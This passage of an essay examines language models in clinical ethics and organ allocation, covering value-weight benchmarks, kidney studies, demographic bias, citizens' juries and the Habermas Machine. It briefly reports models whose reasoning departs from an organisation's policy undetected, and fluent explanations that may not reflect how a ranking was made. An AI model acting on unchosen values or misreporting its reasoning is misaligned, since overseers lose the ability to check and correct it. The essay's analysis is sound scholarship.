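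In one case, a baby born 15 weeks early is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She might survive, perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The only options are to continue intensive care or to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and tagged whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards each value. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. In every remaining case, either option meant giving something up.

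The researchers gave the cases to 12 models in January 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2, Grok 4, Sonar Pro, GLM 4.6 and Ernie 4.5 VL. Each model answered every case ten times, in the role of an experienced physician. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered every case once. Neither the models nor the physicians saw the tags.

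### From choices to weights

To infer the weights, the researchers count "promotes" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1. For each value, they subtract the second option's number from the first's to get a difference, *d*. They then assume that:

log-odds of choosing the first option = (*w*₁ × *d*₁) + (*w*₂ × *d*₂) + (*w*₃ × *d*₃) + (*w*₄ × *d*₄)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing an option to the chance of not choosing it. Software finds the four weights that best fit a decision-maker's answers to all 50 cases.

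One case concerns a psychiatric emergency, in which the doctor can hold the patient in hospital involuntarily or allow them to leave. The benchmark tags the hold as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and violating autonomy and justice. The tags for discharge in this table are assumed, to complete the example:

| Value | Hold | Discharge | Difference | Physicians' weight | GPT-5.2's weight |
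|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Justice | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights follow from the published results. Justice is the baseline, set at zero, so a negative weight means that a value counts for less than justice. The choice of baseline does not affect this case because the four differences add up to zero.

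- Physicians: (0.32 × −2) + (0.21 × 1) + (0.04 × 2) = −0.35, which is a 41 per cent chance of choosing the hold.
- GPT-5.2: (−0.22 × −2) + (0.41 × 1) + (−0.04 × 2) = 0.77, which is a 68 per cent chance.

These are the formula's predictions, not actual votes. In at least three-quarters of the cases, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all ten times, so its real rate in any one case is usually 0 or 100 per cent. The weights describe a tendency across 50 cases and do not capture what made the model so consistent in a particular case.

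Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of a value = *e*^(its weight ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all four values

They set *T* at 0.262 because this best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. Some of the resulting profiles are:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
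| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

### Divided physicians, consistent models

The physicians often disagreed. In the median case they split about 18 to 7, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option was chosen by more than 70 per cent of them. A typical model gave the same recommendation in at least nine runs out of ten on 82 per cent of the cases. On average, the models' recommendations did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005.

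The models recommended one of the two options 99 per cent of the time even when the researchers did not tell them to choose, so that instruction does not by itself explain their consistency. When the researchers reworded the cases, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual answer less than 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the text stayed the same. The figure rose to 23 per cent when the researchers reversed the meaning of a phrase, for example by changing which treatment the patient wanted.

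Twenty-five physicians each answered once, while one system answered ten times, so much of the physicians' spread probably comes from differences in their views. A single physician might also be quite consistent, although the unstable answers that Boerstler and colleagues found in their kidney surveys suggest that people may waver more than the models do.

Eight of the 12 models had profiles no further from the physicians' pooled profile than those of 95 per cent of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave much less weight to autonomy.

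This test is generous because the share that individual physicians gave to autonomy ranged from 17 to 81 per cent, so a model can be far from the average and still pass. The test also ignores the direction of the difference, so Claude Opus 4.5 passes even though its share for nonmaleficence is 52.6 per cent and no physician's was above 38.3. Under a second statistical method, which pulls each physician's profile towards the group average because 50 single answers reveal little, Claude Opus 4.5 and three more models were also probably outside the range. The claim that most models resemble some physician therefore depends on the method.

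The weights also depend on the tags, and physicians did not fully agree on how to tag the cases. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed 59 per cent of the time, and they matched the original tags 70 per cent of the time. They usually disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all, not about whether it helped or harmed it. With the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order of all four. The models' distances from the physicians changed less. The finding that GPT-5.2 is far from this panel is therefore more reliable than its exact ranking of the four values.

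The panel was also small, and its members were unpaid volunteers recruited mostly through academic hospitals. Physicians elsewhere might put less weight on autonomy. The forced choice rules out what doctors often do with a hard case, such as asking a colleague, gathering more information or negotiating with the family.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A model that always gives the same answer to a question that divides physicians seems to leave something out. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three things that people might want from it instead:

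- *Overton pluralism*: the model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully adopts whatever perspective its user specifies.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen population.

An Overton-pluralistic model would explain the case for both holding and discharging the psychiatric patient. A steerable model would follow the hospital's policy on involuntary treatment. If physicians split 18 to 7, a distributional model would recommend the less popular option in 28 per cent of its answers.

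The VALUEPRISM models did fairly well on the first kind of pluralism. Chandak and colleagues calculated the share of values each written answer mentioned on each side, then averaged the two shares. An answer that discussed both values favouring the hold but only one of the two favouring discharge would score (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The average score was 0.86, although the models seemed to give more space to the side they recommended. The models did badly on distributional pluralism because their answers hardly varied. The researchers left steerability for later work.

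Overton pluralism suits advice because the patient or family still has to decide, and a one-sided answer could leave out a reasonable option. They can then steer the model by telling it what matters to them. Distributional pluralism seems less useful here because someone who asks once gets only one answer, and it doesn't help them that the model would have given other people different ones.

Allocation requires deciding who gets the kidney, and a list of reasonable views does not settle that. Such a list is more useful earlier, when a committee is choosing its policy or citizens are using a model as a mediator. A distributional model would work like Freedman's sampled weights, giving each patient a chance that reflects the spread of opinion. An agency could defend that as a kind of lottery, but using an ordinary random number generator would be more transparent. Steerability fits allocation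 best because it lets people outside the model set the ranking and have the same one applied to every patient.

### Models choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models the choices that people had faced in earlier surveys on kidney allocation. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

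One test used Freedman and colleagues' eight kinds of patient. The models agreed with the public about the top two and the bottom two, but many of them put light drinking ahead of youth, while the public put youth first. Some models let a single attribute decide every choice. Both DeepSeek models always chose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, regardless of health or drinking, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Griffin called this relation trumping. The public was more flexible, and tended to prefer a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

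In harder cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study, most models often chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list. But some of the human majorities were narrow and unstable, so disagreeing with those majorities is weak evidence that a model was wrong.

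When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it in many kinds of cases, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

Training can bring a model's choices closer to those of a particular population. Training Qwen 3 14B on 3,960 human decisions raised its accuracy at predicting further choices by the same people from 58 to 77 per cent, but a simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78 per cent. Training also made the language models opt for a coin flip more often, though mostly in cases where the person had made a choice.

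Newer models were far more willing to leave the decision to chance in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, which tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Seven took the test both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through the problem before it answers. In the test, two patients needed the same kidney. Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs in the past, and Patient A had not.

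| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to Patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most of the models' remaining answers left the choice to chance. In a related test, people and models rated patients' responsibility for such behaviour almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But the models rated it much more unfair to let the behaviour decide who got the kidney, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

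The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patients in the earlier study usually differed in some way that could affect how much they would benefit, whereas here they differed only in past behaviour, and even its medical effects were equal. That leaves blame as the only reason to prefer Patient A, and some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did not count drinking against a patient for that reason. The models gave the answer an egalitarian would give, and the researchers describe the gap between the models and the public without claiming that the public is right.

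Renaming the third option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" did not change the models' preference, but changing the medical problem sometimes did. When answering without reasoning, Claude Haiku left every kidney and lung cancer case to chance, yet it chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of the hip replacement cases. The hip cases included the fact that smoking complicates recovery, which is a better reason to choose the non-smoker than blaming the smoker. Still, a hospital that tested the model only on kidney cases would not have expected it to favour non-smokers for hip replacements.

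### Effects of patient identity

In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used real American transplant records to ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro to allocate 20 kidneys, each among 15 medically compatible candidates. They shuffled the candidates to account for order effects. They note that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation had already announced work on language models for organ allocation.

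Half of the trials left out blood type, height and weight. In those trials, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the list would predict, while Gemini favoured men. When the models were given all the information, their choices came closer to the proportions of women and men on the list.

The results also depended on the task. Gemini picked Black candidates as its single choice less often without the medical details than with them. But when it had to rank all 15 candidates, leaving out the same details moved more Black candidates towards the top. A hospital could therefore change which group benefits by asking for a full ranking instead of a single choice.

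These results do not prove that gender or ethnicity caused any choice, because real candidates also differ in waiting time, distance and many other factors. A cleaner test changes only the patient's identity. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) cites a benchmark that did this and found that models judged severity and allocated care differently depending on the patient's nationality, religion and body type. In emergency triage, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that language models substantially outperformed older machine-learning methods, but that many prominent models favoured some demographic groups over others.

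Judging a patient to be more or less sick because of their nationality is a bias, not a rival view about how to rank values. Nobody on the Seattle committee would have needed a theory of pluralism to see that it is wrong.

### One ranking for everyone

A doctor with unusual priorities affects only their own patients, who can ask for a second opinion. Suppose 25 physicians are split 18 to 7 over a dilemma, and each sees 40 patients who face it. Then 720 patients will hear one recommendation and 280 will hear the other. If all the physicians rely on one consistent model, all 1,000 patients will hear the same recommendation, and a second doctor using that model will only repeat it. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture.

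Uniformity is a serious worry for advice, because patients with different values may need different recommendations. It is less of a problem in allocation. The American lung score applies one ranking to the whole country, and patients would have good reason to complain if each hospital used its own. But a committee proposed the score's weights in public and a board voted on them, whereas a model's ranking is a by-product of training that nobody chose, and few people would notice if it changed.

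Publishing each model's value profile would help hospitals see how it weighs competing values, but a profile goes out of date quickly. When Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it gave autonomy about twice the share that GPT-5.2 had given it and justice less than half. Its usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. A profile of four broad values also reveals little about how a model would choose between patients. Two models could both give justice 40 per cent while one favoured the youngest patient and the other the one who had waited longest.

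A doctor could consult several models instead of one. The models' value profiles differed about as much as the physicians' did, but any two models made the same recommendation in 60 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with 38 to 82 per cent for any two physicians. A doctor who consulted a group of models would therefore probably hear less disagreement than one who consulted colleagues. Someone would also have to choose the models and decide how many votes each one gets, as in a moral parliament. Such a panel seems more useful for flagging cases than for deciding them. If the models disagree, a person should review the case. Agreement would be less informative, since most of the models in Dickerson and colleagues' study sometimes leaned the same way against most people.

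The third reply is to have a legitimate body give the model its instructions. The model would then apply a ranking instead of setting one, but only if it followed the instructions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely their reasoning followed an organisation's policy still reached similarly accurate decisions. An agency that checked only decisions could therefore miss a model that was using other values until a case arose in which those values produced a different decision.

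Language models can misapply even simple rules. Murray and colleagues told three models exactly how close a donor and candidate had to be in height and weight, and which blood types matched. The models judged 80 to 88 per cent of the pairs correctly. Newer models may well do better, but a spreadsheet with the right data would make no mistakes. When a committee has already fixed its weights, a points formula is a safer way to apply them than a language model.

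A language model is more useful where the rules need information from a doctor's free-text notes, or where the instructions leave room for judgement. But if a committee instructs the model to balance urgency against expected survival without specifying the weights, the model has to choose *w*. It would then have machine authority over that part of the decision, even though the committee wrote the instruction.

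## Deliberation by citizens, with and without a machine mediator

People could choose an algorithm's weights through deliberation, in which they exchange reasons before they decide and may change their minds. The kidney surveys instead recorded choices that people made in about 15 seconds each, and the Pittsburgh participants built their models separately.

Deliberation is supposed to improve people's existing views before they are counted in a vote. It does this partly by giving people information. Someone who favours a queue for ventilators may not have thought about who can reach the hospital quickly. People also have to give reasons that others can question. Some then change their minds, as members of the American lung committee seem to have done after a specialist explained the problems of hard-to-match patients.

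Governments have used such procedures for decades. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* reports more than 800 cases since 1971 in which a representative group of citizens deliberated on policy. Public authorities usually make the final decision.

### NICE's Citizens Council on severity

NICE measures the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poorer health is a fraction of one. Suppose one treatment raises people with a mild illness from 0.8 to 0.9 QALYs a year for ten years, and another raises people with a severe illness from 0.2 to 0.3 for ten years. Each yields one QALY per patient, but many people would treat the severely ill first.

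At a three-day meeting in early 2008, NICE asked its Citizens Council, a group of members of the public, whether its committees should take severity of illness into account and, if so, whether to weigh it alongside the other evidence or build it into the QALY calculation. The Council's report, *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008), was written in the members' own voice.

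According to NICE, Council members voted 24 to 2 that severity should count, and all 24 wanted committees to take it "into consideration" instead of changing the QALY calculation. This left the committees to judge how much weight severity should get. The 24 members thought QALYs already reflected severity to some extent, and that extra weighting would make them harder to understand and might distort them.

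In November 2008 the Council considered when NICE should recommend treatments that cost more than its usual range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Only two of the 29 members thought it never should, according to NICE's *Departing from the threshold*. The others voted on each item in a list of possible exceptions.

It is hard to tell how much the Council changed policy. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that the agency's Board ultimately endorses its values, and that the Council was one influence among several, including government policy, research and public consultation.

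In 2022, NICE introduced a severity modifier, which came close to what the Council had advised against. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* describes how the modifier multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients would otherwise lose a large enough amount or share of their future health. A treatment that costs £40,000 per QALY then counts as costing about £33,300 with the lower multiplier or £23,500 with the higher one.

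NICE made the change after reviewing its methods, and there is no sign that the 2008 vote led to it. The agency later held another public dialogue to learn more about how much extra weight people would give to severe disease. A fixed multiplier is cruder than a committee's judgement, but patients can look it up and argue that it should be higher.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers chose jurors to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid each £500. Jurors questioned expert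 witnesses, some of whom argued for one side while others gave a neutral account. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

The jurors compared three systems in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and dealing with offenders. They discussed each situation in small groups and then voted anonymously.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
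|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | below human experts | full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Random forest | equal to human experts | partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Deep learning | above human experts | none | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

For kidney transplants, 33 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system even though it gave no explanation. They expected it to waste fewer organs and spare patients a failed transplant. In recruitment and criminal justice, more jurors wanted explanations, partly so that people could learn how to improve their prospects and challenge biased decisions.

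One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But most people on a waiting list aren't matched on any given day, and they have the strongest reason to ask why. One juror worried that the data would favour people who were already fairly well, because patients too ill for a transplant would be missing from the records.

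The vote also left open the main allocation question of what counts as a good match, which someone must define before a system can match kidneys accurately.

The organisers' choices may have affected the result. Jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor, but for recruitment and criminal justice they heard from people who would use the systems, not people the systems would be used to assess. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to create clear choices, though in practice a simple model can sometimes be as accurate as a complex one.

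The votes also don't show how far five days of discussion changed the jurors' minds, because the jurors had answered a different question beforehand. At that point, 23 of the 36 said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports separate surveys that found a similar preference for accuracy without a jury. The juries added a record of people's reasons, and their findings informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions.

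### The Habermas Machine

Citizens' juries take days and involve few people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a faster method. They built a system of language models at Google DeepMind and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who talks to each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept:

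1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many candidate "group statements" from these opinions.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
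5. The participants rate and rank the selected statements themselves. The winner goes back to the group, and each person writes a private critique of it.
6. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The fourth step tends to favour compromise. Suppose that five people discuss whether younger patients should get ventilators first, and the model drafts three statements: A (the young should come first), B (age should count only between patients with similar chances) and C (age should never count). The predicted rankings are:

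| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | A | B | C |
| Two people | C | B | A |
| One person | B | A | C |

Three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins although only one person ranks it first. The system's designers give the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. It selects any statement that beats each of the others head to head. If the majorities form a circle, as they did with the three doctors and the ventilator, it compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. Tessler and colleagues also required a rule whose result doesn't change when near-copies of a statement are added. If the model drafted A four times in slightly different words, the copies would not split A's support.

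### Mediators, majorities and minorities

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from a website that recruits people for research and were not a representative sample. A separate group of 200, recruited to match the population, took part in an online citizens' assembly.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write group statements. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time.

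The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

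The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20 percentage points, and a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups that began at three to two. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

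In another experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not increase. With a mediator, views converged even in the rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

The minority made up 29 per cent of the average divided group. The first statements gave its views the same weight, 29 per cent, on a statistical measure of where the wording lay between the two sides. After critiques, that weight rose to 36 per cent, more than the minority's share of the group. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

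The citizens' assembly had similar results. Its members discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, and there was some evidence that their views shifted in a common direction on five. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system can't check facts, so a group that began with a false belief about transplant survival could have ended up agreeing on it.

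### Later evidence and criticism

The experiment does not seem to have been independently repeated, but researchers have tested related uses of language models. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information that the others lacked, and it pointed to a different candidate. A language model that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the model and 52 of 92 groups with it.

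This is good evidence that a machine can help people pool facts. It is weaker evidence about value conflicts because the task had a right answer, the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. A group counted as successful only if it was unanimous, and groups with the model were also much more likely to be unanimous. Unanimity helped when they agreed on the right candidate, but we can't tell by counting facts whether a group that unanimously picks Agnes over Bilal has chosen well.

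Minorities may fare worse with other systems. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions, and found that the models tended to under-represent minority positions. The models wrote general summaries without critiques from the people whose opinions they were summarising. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated only moderately with human judgements (about 0.48).

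Some critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, also thinks the system overvalues agreement, and adds that it reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their discussion without sharing every view in it.

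The objection about privacy seems stronger. Participants give their reasons to the system and never have to answer anyone who disagrees. Someone who would deny ventilators to the old can say so without facing a 70-year-old. A follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, accepts that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that develop when people meet, but notes that people can be more candid in private. It also reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

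The machine's apparent authority can also put pressure on participants. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg warned in *Science* in May 2025 that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it more objective than it was. By contrast, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if it involved AI, though they had not seen what such a system could produce.

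A machine can play a smaller part, chairing the discussion without drafting a common position. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberations of this kind in six middle-income countries. Participants read balanced briefings, talked to each other by video and questioned experts, while software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and stepped in when people were rude.

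### Public input and a model's principles

Public input can also shape the general principles that a language model follows. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people can submit short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model to follow it.

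This was closer to preference aggregation than deliberation, because people voted on statements without discussing them. The follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine makes the same general criticism of Polis, saying that it may miss the reasoning behind people's views. The resulting principles, like the broad value profiles of language models, are too general to show which patient should come first.

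*Aligning AI with Public Values*, a later study by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, had 114 Americans discuss, first with a chatbot and then with each other, how a model should describe a video of a presidential debate. They then voted on possible changes to the model. Discussion did not remove the need to choose a voting rule, because the voting method significantly affected the outcome. Some participants also doubted that developers would act on the result.

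### A shared statement without a number

Suppose a group discussing ventilators agrees that "survival should matter most, but younger patients deserve some priority because they have had less of their lives." Agnes, Bilal and Chloe might all accept this. But in the earlier formula, the statement fits a *w* of 0.5, which gives the ventilator to Agnes, a *w* of 1, which gives it to Bilal, and perhaps even a *w* of 1.5, which gives it to Chloe.

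A system that seeks the most widely acceptable wording may encourage this kind of vagueness. The follow-up essay warns that large groups could end up with short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding a common position in each, and combining those positions in stages. Disagreement about *w* could disappear at any stage, although people could check the statement each time.

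NICE's committees could treat severity as a vague consideration because they had time to discuss each treatment. Software that ranks patients for a liver needs a number or a rule, and letting a language model fill in the missing *w* would give a machine the authority to set it.

Equal votes may also be the wrong starting point, because some people have more at stake than others. Spang and Coeckelbergh raise this problem in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, and it is especially serious in allocation, where a patient who may die without a kidney has far more at stake than a healthy juror. That is a reason to make sure patients are heard, but giving them more votes could favour whichever patients turned up. For example, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old on the same waiting list both have a great deal to lose but may want opposite rules.

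Framing affects juries with or without a machine. The Citizens Council chose between two ways of using severity, and the 2019 jurors chose between three systems. Neither list included every reasonable option. An agency could reduce this problem by letting jurors add options and by wording the same question differently for several juries. If the juries still reached similar conclusions, the result would deserve more confidence.

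### From a jury's conclusion to a weight

A jury can produce a number if the organisers ask for one. Suppose that 18 jurors have heard from doctors and patients, and agree that younger patients should have some priority for ventilators. The next steps could be:

1. *Ask for an exchange rate.* Each juror says how much better a 60-year-old's chance of survival must be to balance a 50-year-old's claim to priority. An answer of ten percentage points means that *w* is 1, because ten years are then worth ten points.
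2. *Combine the answers.* Suppose that ten jurors say seven points and eight say 12. The median answer is seven, which makes *w* 0.7, so Agnes beats Bilal by 87 to 84.5. The mean is about 9.2, which makes *w* 0.92, so Bilal beats Agnes by about 92 to 89.
3. *Show the jurors what follows.* The formula applies the same rate to every age gap. Even at 0.7, Chloe gets almost 34 more points for age than Agnes. Jurors who accepted seven points for a gap of ten years may think this is too many, and ask for a cap.
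4. *Let them revise their answers.* They discuss the results, vote again and record their reasons, so that a later jury can tell whether new evidence should change the weight.

The choice between median and mean determines who gets the ventilator, and the jurors should make it before they see which patient it favours. The median's advantage is that one juror can't shift it far with an extreme answer. The mean takes more account of how far apart the answers are.

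The agency could also preserve the jurors' disagreement by treating every *w* from 0.7 to 1.2 as admissible, which would leave Agnes and Bilal unranked. The jury would then have to decide whether to leave the choice between them to doctors or to a lottery.

Some conclusions are better expressed as a constraint than as a weight. Suppose the jury says no group of patients should be left with almost no chance of treatment. In the earlier example with 100 patients and 50 ventilators, treating those with the best survival chances first saved 40 lives but left one group with a 5 per cent chance of treatment. A minimum chance of 10 per cent would rule that policy out, and the best remaining one would be the weighted lottery, which saves 36. A minimum of 40 per cent would leave only the plain lottery, which saves 30.

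"Almost no chance" could mean 5, 10 or 20 per cent, though probably not 40. The organisers can ask the jurors directly whether they would accept four more deaths to raise the worst-off group's chance from 5 to 30 per cent.

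## Who has the right to settle a value conflict?

A citizens' jury can take days to agree on how much weight to give a patient's age, and the next jury may choose a different weight. A hospital could avoid both problems by letting a well-trained model choose the weight as well as apply it, which would give the model the authority to settle the value conflict.

### The case for machine authority

A model with fixed settings can treat the same patient the same way every time. People find this difficult, as the repeated kidney surveys showed. A machine is also fast, which matters when a donated heart lasts only about four hours outside the body, and it has no personal ties to patients. Anyone with access to it can test it on thousands of invented patients and publish the results, whereas no committee would agree to judge that many cases.

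Human discretion has a poor record by comparison. The Seattle committee discussed candidates' churchgoing, and Pittsburgh's dispatchers sent most of the food to a fifth of the recipients out of habit. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that this kind of problem is hard to detect because people who balance values by intuition can't fully explain why they favored one value over another. Custom and vested interests can therefore influence the result unnoticed. Health agencies are especially exposed because drug companies lobby them heavily. Badano offers an argument rather than data, and wants clearer principles, not machines. But a defender of machine authority can use the same point to argue that a committee's intuition is also opaque and that outsiders can't rerun it.

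But most of these advantages belong to any fixed rule. A points formula is consistent, quick and open to inspection even if a committee chose every number in it. These are good reasons to let a machine apply a ranking, but to justify letting it set one, a defender has to claim that it would choose better than people do. That could be true, because a model can draw on far more of medical ethics than any committee member has read, and it doesn't get tired. Protocols also don't cover every case, and when one they don't cover comes up at three in the morning, both patients may die if the system doesn't choose.

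### Why being right is not enough

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Even if the Pope had direct knowledge of God's will, that would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. Similarly, finding the best possible *w* would not give a machine or a philosopher the right to impose it.

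In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that any current moral theory is the whole truth. He argues that even someone sure of one could not expect to persuade everybody else by evidence and reasoning, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagree, and could lead to domination.

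Doctors make such choices without a vote, so the lack of one can't be the whole objection to machines. But doctors can be held accountable. Under the definition Binns uses, one party is accountable to another if it has to justify its conduct and may face a sanction when the justification fails. A model can't lose its licence, pay damages or lose an election. The hospital that uses the model can be held accountable, but only if it treats the choice as its own. If its managers say the computer decided, the patient has nobody with whom to dispute the decision.

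The patient also needs a reason, and "The model ranked you second" gives only the result. A language model can add a fluent explanation about fairness, but that explanation may not describe what produced the ranking, and nobody has committed to defending it.

If a parliament voted to let a model choose *w*, that would partly answer the objection about standing, since societies already delegate hard decisions to lotteries and judges. But a lottery has no leanings, and a judge publishes reasons for rulings that a higher court can overturn. A model has leanings but lacks these checks. Parliament could let a review body reject the model's *w*, but then the review body would make the final decision and the model's choice would be only a recommendation. That seems sensible, though it gives up much of what the defender of machine authority wanted.

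### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin hoped that people who disagree about values could still agree on how to decide. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, their approach assumes that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. Badano writes that the British health service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all used the approach as a guide.

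Daniels had particular conflicts in mind, such as how much priority the sickest should have over the greatest total benefit, and when small benefits to many people should outweigh large benefits to a few. He thought that general theories of justice were too abstract to settle them. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, sets out the four conditions that a decision process has to meet instead:

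- *Publicity*: the public can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- *Relevance*: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant.
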